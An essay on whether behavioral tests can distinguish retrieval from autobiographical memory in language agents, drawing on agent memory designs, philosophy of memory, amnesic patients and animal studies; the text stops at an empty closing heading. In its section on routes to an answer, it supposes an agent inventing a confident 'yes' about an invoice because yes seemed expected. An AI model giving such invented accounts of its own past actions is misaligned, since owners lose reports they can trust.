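# Can behavioral tests distinguish retrieval from genuine autobiographical memory in language agents?

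## How a language agent keeps a record of its past

A language agent is a computer program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses what to do next. The program gives the model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model's output specifies (such as sending an email, searching a database or editing a file), adds the result to the description and calls the model again. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, so an agent asked in May about something it did in March can describe it correctly and say that it remembers doing it.

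A person who says that sentence is normally reporting autobiographical memory, the memory of events as part of one's own past. When an agent says it, the sentence may mean only that software found a note and copied it into the model's input, which is closer to reading a diary, possibly someone else's. Whether a behavioral test can tell remembering from looking up depends first on the agent's machinery, which determines what the agent could be drawing on when it answers.

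### Weights, context window, external store

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which starts from the fact that language models are "stateless", meaning that they keep nothing from one call to the next. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and at every new call it starts over with only the text the software supplies. Any continuity in an agent's behavior has three possible sources.

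One is the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They hold what the model absorbed from its training text, such as grammar, how invoices work, and that businesses tend to send them monthly. The weights usually stay fixed after training, so what an ordinary agent does will not change them. Sumers and colleagues mention an exception, XTX, an agent whose developers periodically retrained a small language model on its own best past runs. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes another, models that edit their own weights. But this remains unusual. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) still describes the standard agent as a fixed-weight model plus a body of text that the agent can edit.

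The context window is the text the model can read when it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of recent actions. Its size is limited, and software prunes it. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a feature that deletes old tool requests and their results as the window fills up. As the model processes the text in the window, it also stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute everything for each new word. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing this cache with durable memory. The model could usually rebuild the cache from the same text, so the cache adds no record of the past beyond that text.

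Everything else sits in an external store, such as files, a database, or an archive of old conversations. The model cannot read the store directly. A step called retrieval must first find a stored record and place it in the context window.

### From event to answer

A hypothetical bookkeeping agent handles billing for a small furniture maker. On April 2 it emails a café its March invoice. On April 20 the owner asks, "Did you send the March invoice?" Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls what happens in between a write-manage-read loop.

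The event reaches the model as text. The model outputs a request to call the email tool, with an address and an attachment. The software sends the message and returns a line confirming delivery. Sumers and colleagues aptly compare this arrangement to a text game. The model has access to the event only through the request and the confirmation.

Next, the system saves a note. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a design in which the model requests a file operation and the developer's application executes it. A "create" command carries a file path and the text to save, and the application reports that it created the file. The tool comes with a standing instruction that gives the model a reason to save notes: "Your context window might be reset at any moment." Some other systems follow fixed rules, such as summarizing every so many turns, and some use a model trained to manage its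 store through rewards for good results. If the bookkeeping agent saves "April 2: emailed March invoice to café, delivery confirmed," any details the note leaves out, such as the wording of the email or a failed first attempt, will be unavailable later unless another record has them.

As notes pile up, the software condenses them or prompts the model to do so. In Du's example, a user corrects an agent's date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the three dated entries become one undated rule that the user prefers day before month. Similarly, the bookkeeping agent's entries for January, February and March might shrink to "Invoices go out in the first week of the following month." This rule is useful, but it omits the email of April 2. Merging can also remove the record of where a claim came from. Repeated summarizing makes the loss worse. Du describes an agent with fifty interactions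 a day, whose history is summarized at least three times in a week. A rare instruction from the first day, such as never to touch the production database directly, tends to drop out by the third round.

Du's case is only a worked example, but experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports an experiment in which agents worked through a stream of puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Agents that could keep, delete or merge their records of past attempts mostly kept them, and they did better than agents that had to merge them.

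To answer the owner's question, the software has to pick a few records from possibly thousands. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town, gave each of its 25 characters a stream of dated observations. It ranked entries by a combination of recency, importance and relevance, and measured relevance by the similarity between numerical encodings of the query and the entry. Similarity is a rough guide, and Du points out that the user's own words often make a poor query. For example, a note reading "March invoice drafted, waiting for approval" resembles the question about as closely as the note about sending does. If the search returns only the note about the draft, the agent will answer wrongly even though the record is accurate.

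The software then pastes the selected text into the context window, and the model continues from there. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put the cycle into four equations, lightly simplified below:

- Formation: M′ₜ₊₁ = F(Mₜ, φₜ)
- Evolution: Mₜ₊₁ = E(M′ₜ₊₁)
- Retrieval: mₜ = R(Mₜ, oₜ, Q)
- Action: aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

M is the store, and φ is the raw material of the current step, such as tool outputs or the model's reasoning. F turns that material into candidate records, and E merges, corrects or discards them. Q is the task, o is what the agent observes now (including any earlier conversation still visible to it), and m is the retrieved text. The model, π, computes the action a from o, m and Q.

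The last equation matters most for the question of remembering because the event of April 2 does not appear in it. The event can influence the answer only through o, if the exchange is still in view, or through m, if a record of it survived and the search found it. With fixed weights, the model computes each answer from the text in front of it. If a second copy of the same model, which never sent anything to anybody, receives exactly the same text, every possible answer has the same probability. The two replies may still differ in wording, since the software usually picks among likely words at random. The equal probabilities follow from the design, so no experiment is needed to establish them, and they hold for any agent built this way, however capable the model.

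### Four routes to "Yes, I remember sending it"

Suppose the agent replies, "Yes, I remember sending it." Developers can keep a log of all the model's inputs and outputs in order, and this log partly explains the reply.

In the simplest case, the whole exchange takes place in one long session and the context window has not been cleared. The request to send the email and the confirmation of delivery are still in the window, some pages above the question. In this case, the log contains the agent's action of sending the email, the question and the answer, with no memory operation between them.

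If the session of April 2 has ended, a stored note can supply the same information. The log of the new session then shows a request to view the memory directory, the list of files returned, a request to open one of them, the text of that file, and finally the answer. According to Anthropic, Claude's searches through old conversations also appear as tool calls. Some systems instead retrieve once, when the task begins, and an application can do this without a request from the model. The note still has to enter the model's input, so a complete log will include it.

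An agent can answer from general knowledge without any record of the event. Bookkeepers send invoices, and by April 20 the March one has normally gone out, so the weights alone may make "yes" the likely continuation. The log then shows the question followed directly by the answer, with no retrieval between them. The condensed rule about the first week of the month is an awkward intermediate case because the log shows a retrieval, but the retrieved text doesn't mention this particular invoice.

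The agent may also have invented the answer, giving a fluent "yes" that neither a record nor the odds support, perhaps because yes seemed to be the expected answer. In the log, this looks the same as a good guess. Telling the two apart would require varying the question. If the owner asks about the invoice for a month that has not ended yet, an agent that relies on plausibility should stop saying yes, while an agent that invents may well still say it.

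The log also cannot establish that the model's answer depended on a note, even a good one. It establishes only that the note was available. A model with the note in its context window might have said yes without it.

The route also doesn't determine whether the answer is true. That can be checked against the email server's records. An agent can guess correctly or retrieve a note that is wrong, for instance because it wrote "sent" before the message bounced. It uses the same words, "I remember", in all four cases.

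### Episodic memory, in psychology and in software

The difference between a note about April 2 and a rule about the first week of the month resembles the distinction that psychologist Endel Tulving drew between episodic and semantic memory in a 1972 book chapter. Episodic memory, in the definition that Renoult and Rugg (2020) quote in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, keeps track of what happened at particular times and of how those happenings relate to one another in time and space. Semantic memory is organized knowledge of words, concepts and rules, with no record of how the person acquired it. A human bookkeeper who recalls emailing the café just before lunch on a particular Thursday is using episodic memory. Knowing that an invoice needs a number and a due date is semantic memory, and hardly anyone could say when they learned it.

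Tulving recalled in 1987 how he chose the term "episodic memory." At a 1971 conference in Pittsburgh, he heard three talks on "semantic memory" and concluded that the speakers did not mean the kind of memory psychologists had been studying since the 1880s. That kind needed its own name, and "event memory" was already in use, so he took the term "nonepisodic memory" from a small book by S. Munsat and dropped the prefix. Tulving also said that the distinction was not original, since philosophers and students of memory disorders had drawn similar ones before.

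Tulving noted in the 1972 chapter that a person who guesses in an experiment on episodic memory may be answering from semantic memory instead. A correct answer about an event therefore does not prove that the person remembers it. The same problem arises when the bookkeeping agent in the invoice example makes a well-founded guess.

Engineers have adopted Tulving's terms, though not always with the same meaning. Sumers and colleagues define an agent's episodic memory as a store of experience from earlier rounds of its loop. *The Future is Agentic* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, says that in practice the phrase often means a stored log of past dialogues, observations or actions. In *MemMachine* (2026), a paper on a memory system for personalized agents, each turn of a conversation counts as an episode, and the system keeps the verbatim record with its time, participants and session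 number. AWS's *Episodic memory strategy*, a feature that Amazon's cloud-computing division sells to developers, instead waits until an interaction seems complete and then replaces the transcript with a compact summary under headings such as situation, intent and assessment.

The boundary between episodic and semantic memory is no firmer. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the framework of Sumers and colleagues for naming the two types without giving them different rules for updating or decay. A lasting fact about a technique goes into the same category of long-term memory as the agent's experience of being corrected by a user yesterday. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe that many agents store episodes, facts and skills as the same kind of text entry, distinguished only by a tag.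 Anyone with access to the store could change the tag.

These records can still be useful. In MemoryArena, a benchmark that Du discusses, agents with an active memory system completed over 80 percent of tasks that depended on earlier sessions, while agents with only a long context window completed roughly 45 percent. But a filing system can also improve someone's work, and nobody supposes that it remembers. Labeling a database table "episodic" doesn't establish whether the agent remembers either. Han and colleagues describe retrieved episodes as "engineered records, not human recollections."

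An agent with such records might still count as remembering on some definition, and Tulving's 1972 definition is fairly permissive. As he later described it in *Episodic Memory* (2002), it rested on materials and tasks, and a database of dated events can meet much of such a definition. His later versions added the self, a sense of subjective time, and autonoetic awareness (the experience of reliving an event as part of one's own past), and a timestamp provides none of these.

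## What makes a memory autobiographical

How much of this an agent would need depends on what a person means by saying that it genuinely remembers. The sentence can make four claims, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

1. The agent has accurate content about a particular event, such as the email of April 2.
2. It knows how it came by that content, for instance by doing the thing, by reading about it or by inference.
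3. The content meets the causal condition. It derives, through a retained trace, from the agent's own earlier experience of the event.
4. Recall comes with autonoetic awareness.

A more demanding claim about memory can be true even when a less demanding one is false. For example, people can vividly relive events they never witnessed. They can also carry a trace of an event without knowing it.

Behavior provides its most direct evidence about accuracy. The owner of the furniture business can ask the bookkeeping agent how it worded the email, or whether the first attempt failed, and compare the answers with the mail server's records. The details have to be hard to guess, because a model that knows how invoicing works will get the obvious ones right without any record of what happened.

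Testing whether the agent knows its source takes more work. If it says it found the information in its notes, a tester can check this against the log. But an agent that gives the same explanation every time will usually be right, so the tester has to vary the source (the agent's own note, a colleague's note, no note at all) and see whether the explanation changes. People also have to work out their sources, and research cited by the philosopher Kourken Michaelian in a summary of the 2016 book *Mental Time Travel* suggests that they rely partly on features of the content, such as how detailed it is.

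Even accuracy and a known source aren't enough for remembering in the ordinary sense. *Extended and Constructive Remembering* (Sutton and Windhorst, 2009) gives the example of someone who remembers *that* a bee stung him at 18 months, perhaps because his family has always said so. His belief about his own past is true, and he can say where he got it, but he doesn't remember being stung.

### A trace of the event

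C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, two philosophers, tried to say what such cases lack in a 1966 paper called *Remembering*. Sutton and Windhorst quote their answer, which has three conditions. A person remembers something if and only if:

- he now represents it, within certain limits of accuracy;
- he observed it or, if it was something private such as an itch, it was his;
- his past experience of it was operative in producing a state, or a series of states, in him that was finally operative in producing the present representation.

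An "operative" cause is one that actually does the work, even if something else would have brought about the same result.

The third condition causes most of the difficulty, because a causal chain can run from an experience to an accurate description without anybody remembering anything. In one of Martin and Deutscher's examples, Kent has an accident and tells Gray about it. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, and Gray later tells him the story. Kent can now describe the first accident, and his description goes back to his own experience through Gray, but he has relearned the event. Martin and Deutscher allow prompting, even a lot of it, but they require that a state the accident left in Kent, the memory trace, also be at work while Gray is talking. They call the trace a "structural analogue" of the event, meaning that it has at least as many features as there are details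 Kent can relate.

The trace must also supply the content. *Beyond the Causal Theory* (Michaelian and Robins, 2018) illustrates this with Roger, who goes to a magic show where hypnosis leaves him highly suggestible. A friend later describes the show, and Roger accepts the account. The suggestibility caused by the show helps explain what Roger now says, but the content comes from his friend.

A person can meet all of these conditions without realizing that he is remembering. In Martin and Deutscher's example, a painter sets out to paint an imaginary farmyard, and his parents recognize it as a farm he saw once as a child. He believes he invented the scene, but Martin and Deutscher hold that he is remembering the farm, because nothing else would explain so close a match. An agent retrained on its own past runs could be in the same position. It might reproduce the wording of an old email and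 present it as new, so an agent's denial that it is remembering wouldn't settle the question either.

The philosopher Dorothea Debus objects that a memory is genuine only if the person gives it some weight when forming judgments about the past, which the painter does not do with the image. Michaelian and Robins reply that this seems to be a condition on memory for experienced events, not on memory in general. They add that a causal theorist persuaded by Debus could simply adopt the extra condition.

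Research on human recall has given the causal theory more trouble. When people recall an event, they build the scene at that moment from several experiences, general knowledge and things they have heard since. Sutton and Windhorst describe a witness who sees a car crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone tells her it was green, and she comes to remember it that way. Her recollection is now more accurate, but the color comes from the conversation, so by Martin and Deutscher's criteria she isn't remembering it.

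Some causal theorists, such as Sarah Robins and Michaelian in earlier work, have responded by loosening the theory to let recall add new content as long as some of the content comes from the experience. This handles the witness's case fairly well, since her picture of the collision still comes from seeing it. It remains unclear how much of the content must come from the experience.

For an agent, "experience" in the causal condition can mean that the system took part in the event and registered it. Whether the event felt like anything to the agent is a separate question, about autonoetic awareness. Even on this minimal reading, behavior is only indirect evidence of a trace. Kent's case suggests testing whether the subject can go beyond the prompt. "Did you send the March invoice?" contains nearly everything the agent needs to say, while "What went wrong the first time?" contains much less.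 An experimenter can also delete the note and ask again several times. If the answers change, they probably depended on the note. But neither test can establish that the note came from the agent's own action, which requires finding out who wrote it and when.

### Remembering without a trace

Michaelian later gave up the causal condition altogether. *Mental Time Travel* addresses the old question of how remembering an event differs from merely imagining it, and Michaelian answers that remembering is a kind of imagining.

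Michaelian's argument starts from evidence that one cognitive system builds both remembered pasts and imagined futures. An imagined future event hasn't happened yet, so the system has to assemble it from experiences of other events. If the same system assembles remembered scenes, some of them may contain a lot from the experience of the original event, some a little, and some nothing. Michaelian sees no difference in kind between scenes that contain a little and scenes that contain nothing, since the same process may produce both. On this "simulation theory", to remember an event is to imagine it as an episode from one's personal past, using a reliable system, meaning one that tends to produce mostly accurate representations.

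Critics, including Robins, question whether this theory can separate remembering from confabulation. Suppose that Roger loses all memory of his past and starts inventing stories about it, one of which happens to match the magic show in every detail. He clearly isn't remembering, and a causal theorist can explain that this is because he has no memory trace of the show. Michaelian would reply that Roger's system usually gets things wrong, so one lucky success doesn't count. This reply is less effective in Kent's case, because Kent could form a reliable picture of his accident if Gray is an honest friend. Michaelian and Robins concede that the theory may need a further condition to exclude relearning.

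Behavioral tests can measure reliability far more directly than they can detect a memory trace. A tester could ask an agent about 500 of its past actions and count the errors. The bookkeeping agent might do well, though, by reasoning from its rule that invoices go out in the first week of the month. Michaelian could say that it is only drawing an inference, not representing an episode. But if the agent also described how it sent the email, and such descriptions were usually right, it is hard to see what else the simulation theory could require, except perhaps the experience of reliving the event.

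### The feeling of having been there

Tulving (1985), in *Memory and Consciousness*, looked at what remembering is like for the person remembering. Autonoetic, or self-knowing, consciousness gives a person an "awareness of his or her existence and identity in subjective time", which stretches from the personal past into the personal future. Tulving paired semantic memory with noetic, or knowing, consciousness.

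Part of his evidence came from an amnesic patient, known in later work as K.C. *A Theory of Autobiographical Memory* (Klein, German and colleagues, 2004) reports that K.C. could play a hand of bridge as long as nothing interrupted the bidding, but he couldn't recall a single experience from his life or say what he would be doing tomorrow. Klein and colleagues conclude that, besides stored information about events, autobiographical memory requires a person to be able to reflect on his own mental states, to feel that his thoughts and acts are his, and to think of himself as existing through time.

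Tulving also proposed a way to measure autonoetic consciousness. In two experiments, people studied a long list of pairs such as "musical instrument" and "violin". They then tried to recall the second word of each pair, first with no help, then with the category as a cue, and finally with the category and its first letter. For each word they produced, they reported whether they "remembered" seeing it in the list or just "knew" it had been there. People gave more "remember" answers when they recalled words unaided and more "know" answers when they had the most help.

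In *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, De Brigard argues that Tulving's concept of autonoetic consciousness is unsound and that episodic memory doesn't require it. Tulving presented it as a feeling that sets remembering apart from imagining, but he also held that people need it to imagine their own futures. Measurements of this feeling are doubtful too. De Brigard cites Umanath and Coane, who found that most people don't reserve "remember" for events and "know" for facts. Only memory experts came close to using the words as Tulving did. This matters for language models, which learned both words mostly from non-experts.

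A defender of Tulving could reply that episodic memory comes in two kinds, one with the feeling and one without. De Brigard answers that the feeling then can't distinguish episodic from semantic memory, which is what Tulving used it for. That seems right, but people can still use autonoetic awareness as a stricter standard, and many who ask whether a machine "really" remembers probably have something like it in mind.

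### Patient R.B.

*Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (Klein and Nichols, 2012) describes a man, R.B., whose case is evidence that people can recall events without feeling that the memories are their own. R.B. was 43 when a car hit him while he was riding his bicycle. About two months after leaving the hospital, he could recall scenes from before the accident at will, and other people confirmed that the events had happened. But the scenes didn't feel like his. He said that remembering a childhood day at the beach with his family was "[a]s if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation." He accepted that he had a degree from MIT, but his memories of studying there seemed to belong to somebody else. Memories formed since the accident felt normal. He regained the feeling of ownership for his older memories one at a time, in no particular order, and after perhaps eight months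 he felt that they were all his.

Klein and Nichols conclude that memory has two separable components, one that provides the content of an event and one that adds the sense of "mineness".

Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, reads R.B.'s words differently. R.B. said that recalling his student days had "the feeling of imagining", which Roache takes to mean that the scenes didn't feel like memories at all. If so, the case can't show what happens when only the sense of ownership is missing. Klein and Nichols can point to other remarks, in which R.B. insisted that he was "remembering scenes, not facts" and that intellectually he never doubted they were from his life. His words probably can't settle which reading is right. On either reading, though, he recalled real events from his past for months without the usual feeling. De Brigard cautions that nobody seems to have published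 a proper clinical assessment of R.B., which is a problem for both readings.

R.B. had the experience and a trace of it without the feeling of remembering, and Roache also recounts the opposite case. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had a vivid memory of a bomb falling near his family's house during the Second World War, with his father working a pump and his brothers carrying buckets of water. Another brother told him that the two of them had been away at the time. Sacks had only read about the bomb in a letter, but he felt that he remembered it.

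Checking the content of either man's account would have revealed little wrong. R.B.'s own reports revealed his condition, but Sacks needed a witness to learn that his memory was mistaken. Self-reports are also the main behavioral evidence anyone could have of autonoetic awareness in an agent, but they are weaker evidence than in R.B.'s case because a language model learns from human writing how people describe their memories.

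### Notebooks, diaries and quasi-memories

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people, and that he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks. The example involves semantic memory, since an address is a fact. For it to involve episodic memory, the entry would have to describe something Otto did, such as visiting the museum last week.

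Martin and Deutscher had already considered similar cases. In one, a student who can't memorize a chemistry text burns the formulas into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the exam. They hold that he doesn't remember what he read, even though the causal chain never leaves his body. In the other, imaginary creatures receive metal boxes at birth and can't remember anything when separated from them. Martin and Deutscher hold that these creatures do remember, because when connected to the box they remember as humans do, without putting questions to it. Sutton and Windhorst conclude that a trace may sit outside the body, provided that it comes from the experience and causes the remembering in the right way. They report Clark's view that Otto qualifies if he uses the notebook automatically, without first consulting it and then interpreting what he finds. Robert Rupert, a critic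 of the extended mind, replies that human memory has specific features that Otto and his notebook probably lack.

Whether the bookkeeping agent's store is more like the box or the palm depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. If the agent is the model alone, the retrieved note is outside information, and the model recounts the event much as Kent recounts what Gray told him. If the agent is the whole system, including the software and the store, the note is a state that the event left inside it, and the owner's question is the prompt. The second view fits ordinary usage better, because the model by itself never sent an email. But when the model requests a file, reads it and interprets it, the system looks more like Otto consulting his notebook than like a creature with its box.

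A diary read after amnesia is a clearer case. A woman who has forgotten a trip and reads her own account of it has accurate information about the trip and knows where she got it. Under the causal condition, she has relearned the trip, unless reading the diary revived a surviving memory trace. A patient whom Stuss and Guzman described in 1988 may have been in this position. Klein and Nichols report that he lost most of his personal history and relearned it, but that it seemed to him like stories other people had told him. De Brigard thinks it is unclear whether he relearned those events or recovered them, so the causal condition can be hard to apply to a real person.

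Sydney Shoemaker introduced quasi-memory in 1970 to answer an objection to John Locke's theory of personal identity. Philosophers usually read Locke as saying that someone is the same person as whoever had the experiences he remembers. Critics found this circular, since people can only remember their own experiences. Quasi-memory avoids the circularity because the experience need not be the person's own. In Derek Parfit's version, a person has an accurate quasi-memory if he seems to remember an experience, someone had that experience, and the apparent memory depends on it causally in the right kind of way.

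Marya Schechtman objects that such a state isn't possible. If the person takes the experience to be his own when it wasn't, he is deluded, and if it was his own, the account still assumes personal identity. Klein and Nichols offer as a counterexample R.B., whose recollections were accurate although he didn't experience them as his.

### The invoice agent, altered

Some experiments swap memories between agents. Suppose someone copies the bookkeeping agent's log into a second agent, which never sent anything. The second agent can describe the email correctly. If the log reads "I emailed the invoice," the second agent will probably claim to have sent it, which is the delusion in Schechtman's dilemma. If the log names the first agent, the second only has a record of what another agent did. The causal condition fails in both cases. The second agent could have a quasi-memory of sending the email,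 but only if the first agent experienced sending it.

An edited log is similar to the case of the witness's green car. Suppose the agent records the wrong date and the owner corrects it. The agent's answer improves, but the date no longer comes from the event, so a strict causal theorist would say the agent doesn't remember it. A simulation theorist would ask whether the system, corrections included, is usually accurate. If someone falsifies the log, the agent fails the test of accuracy and may have no way to notice.

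The oddest case is when a developer replaces the weights with a newer model's and leaves the memory store unchanged. If the old weights were fixed, they never held a trace of April 2, so replacing them removes nothing that came from the event. A person given a new brain, by contrast, would presumably lose the memory. On the view that the agent is the whole system, the trace survives, but its reliability may change because the new model could read the same notes better or worse.

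| Case | Accurate content | Knows the source | Causal condition | Simulation theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R.B.'s beach scene | Yes | Yes, by reasoning | Met | Probably remembering |
| Sacks's bomb | Largely | No | Not met | Unsettled |
| Diary after amnesia | Yes | Yes | Not met, unless a trace revives | Unsettled |
| Agent with its own note | If the note is right | If it can tell who wrote the note | Met only if the store is part of the agent | Depends on track record |
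| Agent with a copied log | Yes, except perhaps for who acted | Only if the log names the first agent | Not met | Unsettled |
| Agent with a corrected log | Yes | Only if the log marks the correction | Not met for the corrected detail | Depends on track record |
| Agent with new weights | If the note is right | If it can tell who wrote the note | Same as with its own note | Needs a new track record |

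Of these cases, only Sacks's clearly involves the feeling of reliving. R.B. lacked it for his old memories, the diary reader lacks it at least at first, and we can't tell whether the agent has it from its words.

### Two attempts to apply the criteria to machines

Boyle and Blomkvist (2024), in *Elements of episodic memory*, compare artificial systems inspired by episodic memory with biological memory feature by feature, rather than giving a single verdict on whether the systems remember. They find that the systems have some key features of episodic memory but differ from it in important respects. The design appears to help the systems learn quickly, navigate, explore and make strategic decisions. Boyle and Blomkvist propose using the systems to compare theories of what episodic memory is for, but also call for work to isolate how much the memory component contributes to behavior. Deleting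 the invoice agent's note is a small-scale attempt to isolate that contribution.

*Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) proposed a "Tulving Test" based on one of Tulving's older experiments. The subject studies a list of 48 common words and then receives 32 cues: eight words from the list, eight strong associates of listed words, eight rhymes and eight unrelated words. One task is to say whether the cue was in the list, and the other is to name a listed word that goes with it. Chauvet gave the test to a small open model, Mistral 7B, and compared its scores with those of Tulving's human subjects.

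With the list and the question in the same prompt, the model recognized every listed word and accepted no others. The human subjects recognized 78 percent in their immediate test. When the list came at the start of a conversation and the questions followed, the model accepted 46 percent of the listed words and between 41 and 50 percent of the others, so it could hardly tell them apart. In the naming task under the same conditions, it failed every time the cue was itself a listed word. It tended to give a common associate, whether or not that word had been in the list. When asked for the first word, the second and so on, it gave words from some other list, which in one run were all fruit. Chauvet interprets these results as knowledge from training outweighing the record of the list.

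These scores come from a small model from early 2024, and Chauvet raises the possibility that they partly reflect how much of the conversation it could use. A more lasting limitation of the design is that it measures only whether the subject gets the words right, although Chauvet opens with Tulving's remark that the awareness of remembering is among the most striking features of recalling the past. The associates are a weak test even of accurate recall, since a model that knows which words go together can sometimes name a listed word without using the list.

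## Tests of memory for what happened, where and when

Chauvet could question the model in words, but researchers who study animals cannot ask a bird whether it "remembers" or "knows", so they went back to Tulving's 1972 definition. An animal's choice of where to look for food can show that it knows what happened, where and when.

### Worms and peanuts

Scrub jays hide food and return for it later. In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) gave the birds peanuts, which keep, and wax worms, which the birds prefer but which rot. Birds in the "Degrade" group had already learned that worms were still good 4 hours after they hid them but inedible after 124 hours.

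Each trial had two rounds of hiding, 120 hours apart. In one round the bird could hide only worms, in one half of a sand-filled tray. In the other round it could hide only peanuts, in the other half. It got the tray back 4 hours after the later round, so the worms were either 4 hours old and fresh or 124 hours old and rotten. The experimenters used a different tray every time and surrounded each one with Lego bricks to make it recognizable. On the test trials they also removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so that the birds could not see or smell any food.

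In the Degrade group, 80 percent of the birds looked on the worm side first when the worms would have been fresh, and every bird looked on the peanut side first when the worms would have rotted. A "Replenish" group makes it unlikely that jays just forget worms sooner than peanuts. These birds always got fresh worms back, so they never learned that worms rot, and all of them went to the worm side first after both delays. For a third group, the worms had vanished by the end of the long delay, as if another animal had stolen them, and 29 percent of these birds went to the peanut side first. The groups were small, with 17 birds across all three in the final analysis.

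Clayton and Dickinson called this "episodic-like" memory because there is no obvious behavioral sign of autonoetic awareness in animals without language. Some skeptics think tests can't establish episodic memory without evidence of that awareness. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Episodic Memory in Animals*, answer that scientists already study pain in animals through behavioral and neural markers, without first proving that the animals aren't zombies that act conscious but feel nothing.

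A more specific objection is that the jay may never think back to hiding the worms. It may just keep its knowledge of each spot up to date, much as someone knows that the milk in the fridge has gone off. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, adds that people know what happened, where and when for many events they don't remember, such as the signing of the Declaration of Independence in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776. They can also vividly remember meeting someone without knowing where or when. On this view, passing the jays' test is neither necessary nor sufficient for episodic memory.

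Boyle and Brown discuss a detailed version of the updating account by Christoph Hoerl and Teresa McCormack, who argue that a mechanism for tracking elapsed time would explain the jays' behavior without any memory of the event. Skeptics usually prefer such accounts as simpler. Boyle and Brown reply that it is unclear what "simpler" means here, because the proposed system has other parts besides the one that tracks time, and episodic memory may itself be old and widespread in evolution. They also describe brain recordings from chickadees, another food-storing bird. A distinctive, barcode-like pattern of activity appears in the hippocampus when the bird hides an item and again shortly before it retrieves that item, but not when it merely visits the spot. This fits memory for the event better than an updated fact about a place. However, the evidence comes from the bird's brain, so someone who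 doubts behavioral tests could fairly take it as a concession that behavior alone is not enough.

Familiarity is another possible shortcut, since a bird might judge the age of the worms by how much its memory has faded. William Roberts and colleagues raised this objection to early versions of the test for rats. According to Crystal, in *Animal Models of Episodic Memory*, he and Wenyi Zhou answered it in 2009 by keeping the delay constant. Rats found chocolate in one arm of a maze, and whether it was there again about two minutes later depended on whether the session was in the morning or the afternoon. The memory was equally fresh in both cases, but the rats still returned more often when the chocolate was due.

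### A question the rats could not expect

All these animals had practiced for the test. An animal that knows what is coming can decide in advance what to do ("skip the left side") and later carry out the plan without remembering the reason for it. Zentall and his collaborators therefore looked for questions that an animal had no reason to prepare for. He gives the example of asking people what they had for dinner last night. Hardly anyone tries to memorize a dinner, and most people have to think back to answer. Somebody who answers "pizza, because it was Monday" is using general knowledge instead.

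Zhou, Andrea Hohmann and Crystal asked rats a question of this kind in 2012. The rats learned two unrelated tasks in a maze with eight arms around a hub. In five arms they foraged for pellets. The other three arms formed a T. At the end of the stem a rat found either six pellets or none, and it could then get more food by turning one way if there had been pellets and the other way if there had not. This let the rats answer the question "Did you just find food?"

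The researchers then gave the rats an unexpected test. A rat foraged as usual in three of the five arms, which held food on one occasion and were empty on another. When it came out, the doors to the two answer arms of the T opened. Nothing in training had connected the tasks, so the rat had no reason to note whether it had found food or to plan a turn. Ten rats took the test once in each condition and answered about as accurately as in ordinary T-maze training. In a further experiment with 15 rats, the researchers temporarily inactivated part of the hippocampus, which is critical for episodic memory in people. This reduced accuracy on the unexpected question but not on an expected one.

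The test's weak point is that the question came right after the foraging. Boyle and Brown note that short-term memory might be enough for some tasks in this literature, and *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* describes brief delays as a common limitation of unexpected-question tests. Zentall replies with the example of a man who gets to his front door without his keys, retraces his steps and recalls that a phone call distracted him. That seems to be an episodic memory, however recent the call was.

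A later experiment from Crystal's laboratory makes the objection less pressing. Rats learned to sniff a list of 4 to 11 odors and then pick the third-to-last one. Later, while they foraged in a maze where the food was under scented lids this time, the researchers unexpectedly tested them on the third-to-last scent. Every rat chose correctly, and the finding held after a 15-minute delay. But the rats knew these odors from the list task, so the smell alone could have prompted them to prepare for a test. Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal (2024), in *Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat*, therefore repeated the experiment with odors new to the rats and again found evidence of replay.

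### Finding chocolate, or being carried to it

In 2013 Crystal and colleagues tested whether rats remember how they got food, which is roughly what psychologists call source monitoring in people. Each of 16 rats got chocolate in two randomly chosen arms of a maze. It walked to one arm by itself, and an experimenter placed it at the food trough of the other. After a delay, chocolate was replenished only in the arm the rat had walked to (other experiments reversed this rule). The rats returned to the replenished arm more often than to the other. They still did so after two days, when they no longer remembered which arms had held ordinary food. After seven days they began to make mistakes about the source.

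Familiarity can't explain this, since both helpings of chocolate came before the same delay, but a plan could. The rats had learned the rule in training, so a rat might have decided to revisit an arm while it was still eating there, and that plan could have lasted two days. Crystal accepts that no single experiment rules out every alternative and relies on several tests that each exclude a different one. This is reasonable as long as one kind of memory explains all the results more easily than a combination of different shortcuts does.

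Even a rat that thinks back to an event may not think of it as something it did. It may retain only that one helping involved a human hand. Johannes Mahr and Gergely Csibra propose that animals have "event memory", which lacks the feeling of remembering that people have. Boyle and Brown suggest that an animal's memory might still be a variant of episodic memory. They compare it with hearts, which have two chambers in fish, three in frogs and four in humans, but which biologists all call hearts. They admit that nobody has a principled way to decide which differences matter, and they doubt that experiments can settle the question until somebody does.

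### The same tests with a log

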